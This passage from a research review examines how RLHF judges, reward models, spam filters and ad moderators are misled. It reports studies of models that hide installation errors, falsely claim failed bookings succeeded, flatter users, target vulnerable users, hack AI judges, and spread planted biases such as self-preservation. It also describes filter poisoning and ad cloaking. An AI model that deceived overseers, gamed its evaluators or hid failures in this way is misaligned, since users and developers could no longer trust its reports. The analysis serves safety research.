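The experiment covered only two tasks and two small models from 2023, its judges worked under time pressure, and its programming reward only simulated a judge. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the work and began by rerunning its code. Their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

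They traced this to missing text. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models never saw the passage, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The policy usually couldn't tell which answer was right, and neither could the reward model, so arguing persuasively was almost the only way to score.

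Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

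Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the judges' information by design, because real judges don't have time to check a long document either. The critics answered that the paper never mentions these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other aids for checking an argument.

The critics are right that the result does not show what ordinary RLHF does when questions are answerable and the reward model can see the evidence. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The human judges in the original study could see the passage, and they still accepted more wrong answers. So the experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the policy has little chance of being right. That can happen in practice whenever a task is beyond the model. Correctness also rose under the oracle reward,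 which suggests that the policy could still learn something from the cut passages.

The objection is weaker for programming. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has shown how much of the effect this explains.

### Newer models, with AI judges

Later experiments remove the missing-text problem but replace the human judge with a language model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that read the full problem and the solution, voted eight times, and stayed fixed during training. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon passed it.

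Here the policy could find right answers. When a program checked the final answer instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. With the AI judge it peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. A still weaker judge failed sooner. (Adding a critic to argue against each solution slowed the decline.)

Tricks that work on one judge often work on others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a policy trained against three AI judges. Together, the judges accepted 41.2% of its wrong answers before training and 73.3% afterwards, with no change in true accuracy. A larger judge not used in the training went from accepting 56% to accepting 85%. Wen and colleagues had expected such transfer to be hard, but it happened here, though only between AI judges. The judge's errors did not come from a lack of knowledge, since in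 a smaller check, a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers.

The errors can be very simple. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote a fluent solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. The policy's accuracy stayed flat under this judge but rose by about 5 points when the reward was based on the correct answer. In 33 of 42 runs, judge hacking began before accuracy on the training problems had peaked, so a policy can get better at the task and at fooling the judge at the same time.

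Unlike people, AI judges with fixed weights cannot compare judgments with each other or grow suspicious. These experiments support the mechanism and show that it does not depend on the policy lacking information. Wen and colleagues' figures are still the best evidence of how large the effect is on people, though the setup probably inflated the figures for the reading questions.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

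Given more time or skill, the judges in these studies could in principle have caught every error. That isn't true when a judge sees only part of what the model did, which is increasingly common because models now run commands and browse the web while the user sees only the final message or a log.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the consequences. Their judge sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever output has the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize

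average of G_obs = the value a judge would expect after seeing the observation

instead of G, the true value. The two differ whenever different events leave the same trace.

In their example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can run the installation normally, so that errors appear in the log, or add an instruction that discards error messages. The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails and, say, 1 more if it hides the failure. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant never tried to install CUDA, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the judge thinks these are equally likely.

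| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, honest logging is worth 3.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 3. The judge also values honest logging at 3.5, but values hiding errors at 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the policy to hide errors, even though the judge reasons correctly and assigns a 50% chance to a hidden failure. In general, hiding errors looks better to the judge as long as the probability they assign to a cover-up is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding. With r = 1, the judge would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to prefer honest logging.

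A judge who is too suspicious can lead the policy to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a bare log means a hidden failure, and the installation works only one time in ten. The best course is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but this judge values stopping at −4.4. An honest attempt averages −2.5, so the policy makes the attempt.

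Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes judges overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's, and gains from it. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy accepts worse results to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if the same event always looks the same to judges, and no policy both is the best and looks the best to them, then any policy that is optimal under RLHF will show at least one of the two failures. The same holds for DPO, which skips the reward model.

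In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues told the learning algorithm what the judge could and could not see. The algorithm found the truly best action in three of them but failed in the case in the table. In that case, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from the judge's choices how much the judge dislikes suppression, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

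### Training on user approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and observed something close to Lang's example. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, who accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong it is.

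When Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had removed the deception that users would have discovered anyway, and the deception that remained was harder to spot.

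They also tested a case where only a few users were easy to exploit. In a setting modelled on therapy, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a small group rewarded encouragement of things like drug use. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize its members from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while advising everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

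Williams and colleagues expect paid judges to be harder to exploit individually than users. A policy usually has no information about the paid judge who will rate an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on judges on average, whereas users give clues in conversation about what will please them. The results come from simulated users, some of them deliberately unrealistic. The 2% finding matters mainly because real feedback needs to resemble the simulation for only a small minority of users.

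Sycophancy is a common form of this problem. Users who hold a false belief are badly placed to judge an answer that agrees with it, because its mistake looks right to them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, paid human evaluators in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were also more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training language models against reward models of these preferences sometimes made their answers agree with users at the expense of truth. Shapira and colleagues note that, unusually for a fault of language models, sycophancy often gets worse after training meant to improve their behavior and tends to grow with model size.

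The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

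The checks before release relied largely on similar judgements. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. Automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

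Unlike the simulations, this evidence comes from a product with real users, but it isn't from a controlled experiment. OpenAI released several changes together, including fresher data and changes to how the model remembers users. It calls its account an early assessment, and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

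### Is "adversary" the right word for a model in training?

Wen and colleagues call their finding "unintended sophistry" because the developers did not intend or ask for misleading answers. Whether the policy itself intended to mislead is a separate question, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did.

For most of the reading questions, the policy had too little of the passage to know the truth, so it was not an adversary in the ordinary sense of someone who knows the truth and works to hide it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes such models better, as made indifferent to truth by this kind of training. They produce empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A detector that spotted deliberately planted deception almost perfectly did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programs, so the two kinds of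 misleading behavior may also differ inside the model.

Williams and colleagues looked for intent more directly, by letting their model write out private reasoning before it answered. Some of this reasoning describes manipulating the user, almost always for the user's supposed good. They warn against reading it as a plan, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. In this case, it justified whatever training had rewarded, even if that meant misreading the facts.

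The word "adversary" can be defended because the judge faces the same problem whether or not the model intends to deceive. Training tries many outputs and reinforces those that win approval, so errors build up where judges are least able to catch them, as they would if a fraudster were choosing them. The booking assistant switched from lying to dissuading users when a filter blocked the lies, and the therapy model singled out the 2% of users who could be exploited. Neither model needed a motive to do this. Lang and colleagues similarly follow a philosophical account of deception that requires only "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth.

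The word "adversary" fits a policy's role in training but not its character. Developers who treat the policy as an adversary have reason to test judges on outputs that training has already optimized to please them, because a judge's record on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how it will do on those outputs. But defences that depend on motive, such as banning a spammer or making spam unprofitable, have no equivalent for a policy. A policy also stops adapting when its training stops, whereas a spammer keeps trying for as long as spam is profitable.

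## Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

An adversary can profit even when judges make no mistakes, because a label records which answer won but not why. If the more accurate answers about knee pain usually recommend a particular brand of running shoe, judges who correctly pick those answers can train the reward model to give higher scores to answers that recommend the brand.

Giving judges more time or training helps against deception because it reduces the mistakes that deception depends on. It doesn't help here because the judges' labels are already correct, and a developer who audits them will find no errors.

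A little algebra shows why more labels don't help either. Suppose a reward model gives an answer w_q points for being accurate and w_b points for naming the brand. If the accurate answer names the brand in every comparison and the other answer never does, the gap between their scores is always

w_q + w_b

If judges pick the accurate answer 80% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.39, as in the earlier example. The fit is equally good whether the model assigns all 1.39 points to accuracy, all to the brand, or some to each. More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of the total more precise but don't show how to divide it between accuracy and the brand.

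### Ordinary words in messages that really are spam

Spam researchers measured this problem long before chatbots learned from human ratings. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008) demonstrates an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark it as spam, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The attacker's aim may be to make recipients give up on the filter and see all the spam again, or to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

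SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The spam filter pulls the scores of rare words toward a preset value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score between 0 and 1 for the whole message. By default, a message scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, one scoring 0.15 or below counts as legitimate, and anything in between is "unsure".

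In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages scores 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.51, which is no evidence either way. A rarer word, found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.91 (before the adjustment for rare words). One message can raise the scores of thousands of words at once, because raising one word's score doesn't lower another's. The ideal attack message therefore contains every word the recipient's legitimate mail might use.

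Nelson and colleagues filled attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each attack message was enormous. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker who knows roughly what the target message will say can use less text. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 messages tested.

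According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the same attack, the mail program Thunderbird and the filters BogoFilter and SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm, though the damage to each would depend on how much weight it gives the algorithm's result.

This is not quite an attack on the judge by the first section's test, because a filter that matched its users' verdicts perfectly would still deliver the legitimate mail. But the attack works only because users label the messages honestly, and more careful users would not stop it.

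The more successful of two defences that Nelson and colleagues tried ignores whether a label is correct and measures what happens when the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the suspect message, then counts the errors each version makes on 50 other messages. In a preliminary test, this caught every message that used the whole-dictionary approach and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against attacks on a particular message, because that message had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50. (The other defence reset the filter's cut-offs, which kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all the spam into "unsure".)

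### A bias attached to the better answers

Hahm and colleagues built the chatbot version of this attack. They call it alignment tampering, because the model in training influences the data that will train it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time it gave an accurate, safe answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI". The rest of the time it gave a poor answer that told the user to do something harmful and didn't mention AI.

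GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then took the place of the human judges. It ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison. When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, only the winning answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. Hahm and colleagues also had 20 people judge answers to 993 prompts. These people chose a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36.05% of cases and did the reverse in 1.31%.

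The researchers then ran the usual steps of RLHF, and repeated the experiment with parts of the setup changed.

| Experiment | Biased answers before | Biased answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Training with PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best-of-16, no trigger phrase needed | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best-of-16, biased answers only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best-of-16, biased answers no better | – | No increase |

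The last row is the most important control. It shows that the bias spread because biased answers tended to be better. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, judges rejected the biased ones slightly more often, and selection did not make the bias more common.

Training also spread the habit of mentioning AI beyond the prompts where the researchers had planted it. Only about a fifth of prompts in the dataset contain "can you", yet the trained model mentioned AI in practically every test answer. OpenAI later found the same kind of spread in a commercial model.

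Nine more serious biases also grew under best-of-n sampling. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals that would help an AI system pursue almost any other goal (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning).

The first of two mechanisms is the ambiguity in the algebra above, which leads the reward model to score the keyword itself favorably. Given pairs of answers that were similar except for the keyword, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. To isolate this effect, Hahm and colleagues used reward models trained on the tampered comparisons to train two models that had no link between bias and quality. When each model's answers were at their best, the bias had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller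 than the jump to 100%.

The second mechanism, described in the first section, can occur without a faulty reward model, because the biased answers really are better. All four outside reward models that Hahm and colleagues used scored the version without "AI" higher in about 70–87% of matched pairs, but best-of-n sampling with them still made the bias more common.

Existing defences had trouble with both mechanisms. Hahm and colleagues tested three methods for making reward models more robust. InfoRM trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial comparisons between answers to different prompts to weaken accidental associations. With WARM, the bias still reached 100% under PPO. InfoRM and RRM held it to 59% and 67%, but the resulting models' win rates against the original reached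 only 64% and 70%, compared with more than 90% for WARM. Based on the algebra, this is probably because the bias helps predict preferences, so InfoRM doesn't train the reward model to discard it, and because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the reward models share.

Repeated rounds of labelling and training lowered quality and did not substantially slow the growth of the bias until the fifth round. It slowed then because both answers contained the bias in 64.52% of the comparisons, up from 3.12% in the first round, which left fewer comparisons that could reward it, and not because the judges had started to disfavor it.

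Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect tampering by generating 512 answers to a prompt and checking whether they formed two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you". The method could help a developer decide which models to investigate, but it is much worse at finding the affected prompts, since 56% of those it flagged did not contain the trigger.

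### How much of this happens in ordinary training?

The jump to 100% comes from an artificial setup. Hahm and colleagues planted the bias themselves and deliberately made most of the competing answers harmful, so the difference in quality was far larger than one would expect between two answers from a commercial chatbot. The training labels came from GPT-4.1. People made similar choices in the survey, but no model was trained on them. PPO also ran with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), although DPO reached 100% with β = 0.1. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether tampering arises in standard training.

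Some of their other tests were closer to ordinary conditions. A slight advantage in quality was enough to triple the bias under best-of-16. In another test, only 5% of the comparisons linked the bias to the better answer and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, but the bias still grew about as much as in the original experiment. A developer reading a random sample of comparisons could easily miss a pattern that appears in one out of twenty.

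A commercial model has also developed a keyword bias that nobody planted. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

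The goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many of them in the example answers it used for later training. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins.

This confirms that ordinary training can amplify an incidental feature that accompanies something developers want. It is weaker evidence about human judges, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was based on people's ratings. Goblins are also easy to notice, and nobody has shown that a subtler bias, such as a mild preference for one company's products, would arise by itself and be linked to quality closely enough to spread. To create that link, an adversary would have to influence the model that writes the answers, for example by supplying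 some of its training examples, but would not have to approach a judge.

### Asking judges for reasons

One remedy for labels that leave out the judge's reason is to ask for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots. Each comparison showed a robot handling the larger or the smaller of two cubes, and the label always favoured the larger. Within each task the larger cube always had the same colour, so a reward model could predict every label from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a reward model trained only on labels was right 54% of the time, or 60% when it also learned from a second task with the colours reversed. With the reason "the cube is larger" attached to each label in both tasks, accuracy rose to 82%.

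The gain depended on how the model used the reasons. The successful method splits the model's representation of each clip into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder. It requires the first part to explain the preference and the remainder to score the same for both clips. In the running-shoe example, this would push w_b toward zero. When the researchers instead added the reasons as a second training target, accuracy was only 62%. Judges may not need to explain every choice, since accuracy was still 78% with reasons on a quarter of the comparisons. The reasons in these experiments were all synthetic and reliable, which real judges' reasons won't be.

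Many newer reward models for chatbots write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so developers can compare those reasons with human judges' reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided expert judges' explanations into separate points and measured how many a reward model also made. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share from 25% to 21%, and the model increasingly praised one answer without comparing it with the other. When the researchers rewarded it for matching both the verdict and the reasons, the share rose to 37%. A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only version. But on a separate set of creative-writing judgements by other people, agreement with the human reasons rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

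Reward models that predict verdicts equally well can have very different effects in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that matched human preferences 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on one benchmark. The first gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. A chatbot trained with the first got worse, while the same chatbot trained with the second improved. Across the reward models tested, the chatbot's later performance correlated only weakly with verdict accuracy on that benchmark (0.37), but very strongly with the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned (0.95). These figures come from a handful of reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and graded how well the reward models' reasons matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, it wrote those reasons to justify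 a verdict it had already been given. The results support checking reasons, but they don't show that human judges can supply good ones.

### What judges can and cannot report

People often can't say which features of an answer swayed them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, who had also said in a survey how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. The ratings were linked to length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, at least as strongly as to text measures of the qualities it had asked about. The reasons people gave for their choices reflected how they perceived an answer more than its measurable features. Someone may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, when its length made it seem so. A reward model trained on that reason would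 still have to learn what "informative" means, and could again learn to equate it with length.

More specific comments were more useful. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This suggests asking judges about particular features of an answer rather than its general qualities.

Scoring accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately runs into a similar difficulty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error independently. As a check, they sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different one. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their overall impression had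 affected the separate scores. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors when the researchers told models to write more assertively. An adversary could therefore raise a separate accuracy score by sounding confident.

Even if judges gave perfectly accurate reasons for their choices, this would address only the first of the two mechanisms in alignment tampering. Judges could explain that they chose an answer for its accuracy and safety, and the reward model could learn to give no credit for the brand. But selection would still favour answers that name the brand whenever those were the better ones. A judge's reason for choosing an answer may leave out whatever else the answer contains. To reduce the bias, developers would need either a separate judgement of whether it is present, which requires knowing what to ask about, or a policy that can produce equally good answers without it.

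## Controlling what judges see and exhausting their attention: content moderation and fact-checking

In the attacks described so far, judges saw the same answer or message as everyone else. An adversary can also choose what judges see, or give them so much to review that they have little attention left for anything else. Fraudulent advertisers have long shown one page to content moderators and another to the public, and a Russian-aligned operation has spent three years sending fact-checkers fakes to debunk. Neither case was an experiment on a trained model, so we mostly have to infer what a classifier would learn from these judges' decisions.

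### A harmless page for the reviewer

A platform checks an advertisement by looking at the ad and the page it links to. The advertiser controls that page and can set the web server to send a harmless version to anyone who seems to be a reviewer, a practice called cloaking. Even a reviewer who reads every word will approve the harmless version, because it breaks no rule.

In 2017, Leathern and Chang wrote in Facebook's *Addressing Cloaking So People See More Authentic Posts* that the hidden pages often featured diet pills, pornography and muscle-building scams. Facebook had begun using artificial intelligence and more human review to compare what its app users received with what its own systems received. It said it had removed "thousands" of offenders in a few months, but did not estimate how many it had missed.

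Cloaking was still a problem in February 2026, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced lawsuits against four scam advertisers in *Meta Takes Legal Action Against Scam Advertisers*. Only one suit, against an advertiser based in Vietnam, concerns cloaking. Meta alleges that the ads offered heavily discounted goods from brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey, and that the linked sites took their card details for goods that never arrived and charged them recurring fees. Meta also described new AI tools for detecting cloaking, but gave no removal figures.

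Lang and colleagues' analysis of hidden errors applies here. An honest shop and a well-cloaked fraud look the same to the reviewer, just as two different events produced the same log in their example. If 5% of harmless-looking pages are cloaked, a reviewer who approves them all will be wrong 5% of the time, and more time or training won't improve on that if the reviewer sees only the page. The reviewer needs information that the advertiser doesn't control, such as the page an ordinary user gets from the same link.

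The approval's effect on a classifier would depend on which version of the page the platform stores with it. If the platform stores the harmless page, the label is right for that page, but the classifier may still learn to treat features the ad shares with the fraud, such as its wording, its web domain or the account that paid for it, as signs that an ad is acceptable. If the platform later fetches the page users see and pairs it with the old approval, the classifier learns to approve the fraud itself. Meta did not explain in either announcement whether reviewers' approvals help train its detection tools.

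### Advertisements that change after approval

An advertiser can also show reviewers the real advertisement and change it later. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game*, written shortly before Canada's federal election of April 2025, calls ads changed this way "chameleon ads". The advertiser submits a harmless ad, perhaps for running shoes, and, once it is approved, replaces it with a fake endorsement from a politician that links to a cryptocurrency scam. The advertiser runs the scam ad for a short time, then restores the original.

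One ad had six versions, four with running shoes and two with well-known Canadian politicians. Facebook's records listed it as active since March 14, but it had run for only 22 hours in total, in short bursts.

Restoring the harmless version also defeats user reports. A user sees the scam and reports it, but the moderator who opens the ad finds a stock photo of sneakers and is likely to dismiss the report. Dismissing it wrongly labels the ad as acceptable and the report as mistaken. A platform that weighs reports by each user's record would then trust that user less. This last step is an inference, since Social Media Lab did not study how Meta uses rejected reports.

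The researchers worked from Meta's public database of advertisements and their own screenshots. They had no access to Meta's review records, so they inferred the order of approval and substitution from the ad versions and their timing. They also could not measure how common the practice is, because Meta often deletes an offender's whole Facebook page and its ads, and does not archive ordinary commercial ads as it does political ones.

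### Scam advertising at Meta

Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham reviewed internal Meta documents for a late 2025 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes republished among its winning work. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

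Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising between January and early November 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

These figures can't be combined to give the rate at which scams get past review. The 134 million are pieces of content that Meta removed, while the 15 billion are times somebody saw an ad. The removals also cover every kind of scam ad, not only cloaked ones. A drop in user reports may mean there are fewer scams, but it may also mean that scams are better disguised or that users have stopped reporting them.

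Much of the fraud also ran for reasons unrelated to fooling reviewers. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, although Stone said this was not a hard limit. A special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. So the revenue figures are evidence of how much fraud ran on the platform, but only weak evidence of how often reviewers were wrong.

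Some of Meta's systems do learn from people's choices, but those people are users, not reviewers. Users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads, because the ad-selection system treats clicks as a sign of interest. When Horwitz placed test ads promising a weekly return of 10%, a Meta tool wrote ten variants and offered to test them all and spend the budget on the best performer. This is close to best-of-n sampling with users' responses as the score. Horwitz declined, partly because some variants made false claims.

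### When reviewers have too much to do

Wen and colleagues' judges had three or ten minutes for each item. In content moderation, an item may also wait in a queue before anyone looks at it. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies and gives ads bought through them special protection. If an automated system flags one of these ads, the ad stays up until a person reviews it. According to Reuters, the review could take days when staff were busy, or never happen. Meta's staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

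Horwitz used this protection in his test. He paid intermediaries signup fees of $30 or less each for access to agency accounts, and told them he planned to break the rules. His ads ran for a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people. When he tried without an agency account, Meta's systems shut the flagged ads down immediately. Human review helped the advertiser because it delayed the removal of ads that a machine had already flagged. In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month, and found that more than 75% of the spending came from protected accounts.

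The documents also include an accuracy figure, though for reports about private messages rather than ads. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Its goal was to reduce that share to no more than 75%. The following year, dozens of people reported a Canadian air force recruiter's hijacked account, which was promoting a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. By then, at least four of her military colleagues had lost money.

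The 96% combines unopened reports and wrong rejections, which would affect training differently. An unopened report may produce no label, whereas a wrong rejection labels a scam as harmless. The documents do not separate the two, but if one in ten of the 96,000 failures were wrong rejections, reviewers would have produced 9,600 wrong labels a week on valid reports and only 4,000 right ones. The most common label for a real scam would then be "harmless", and collecting more labels of this kind would not correct the error.

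Adversaries can make such a backlog worse by filing false reports against honest users, which the next section covers. Reuters found no sign that scammers had caused this backlog. Reuters describes layoffs and a lack of investment in automated detection, although Stone said that Meta had substantially expanded its staff working on scam advertising.

### Rules and words that reviewers take literally

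Even a reviewer with plenty of time can give a harmful label by applying the rules correctly. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that 23% broke the company's rules, while the other 77% violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The ads Meta left alone included fake concert tickets, offers of 80% off a designer brand, and job ads from people pretending to represent large technology companies.

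If the police were right about all 146, reviewers who followed the rules perfectly would label about 112 scams as acceptable. Checking the labels against the rules would find no mistakes. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to pass these scams, and advertisers who learned what the rules didn't cover could write more of them.

Coded language exploits gaps in a reviewer's knowledge rather than gaps in the rules. Reuters describes a Chinese company that says it advertises on Facebook and Instagram and that sought staff with experience distributing "small black goods in Europe and America". This is common Mandarin slang for black-market products, but a reviewer reading a literal translation might picture small items that are black. The phrase appeared on a Chinese job site, where no Facebook reviewer had to judge it, so the example shows only how ordinary coded language can look.

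Reviewers who know a coded term can label it correctly, whereas cloaking fools even experts. But a reviewer who doesn't know the term has no reason to ask about it. If most reviewers approve it, a classifier will learn that it is harmless and pass later ads that use it. Teaching reviewers the term fixes new labels, but the old approvals stay in the training data until someone corrects them, and by then sellers may have moved on to another term.

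### Regulators who searched for scams

Sometimes the company under scrutiny controls what its judges see. In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, its public database of ads, to check how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, the staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator publicly noted the improvement.

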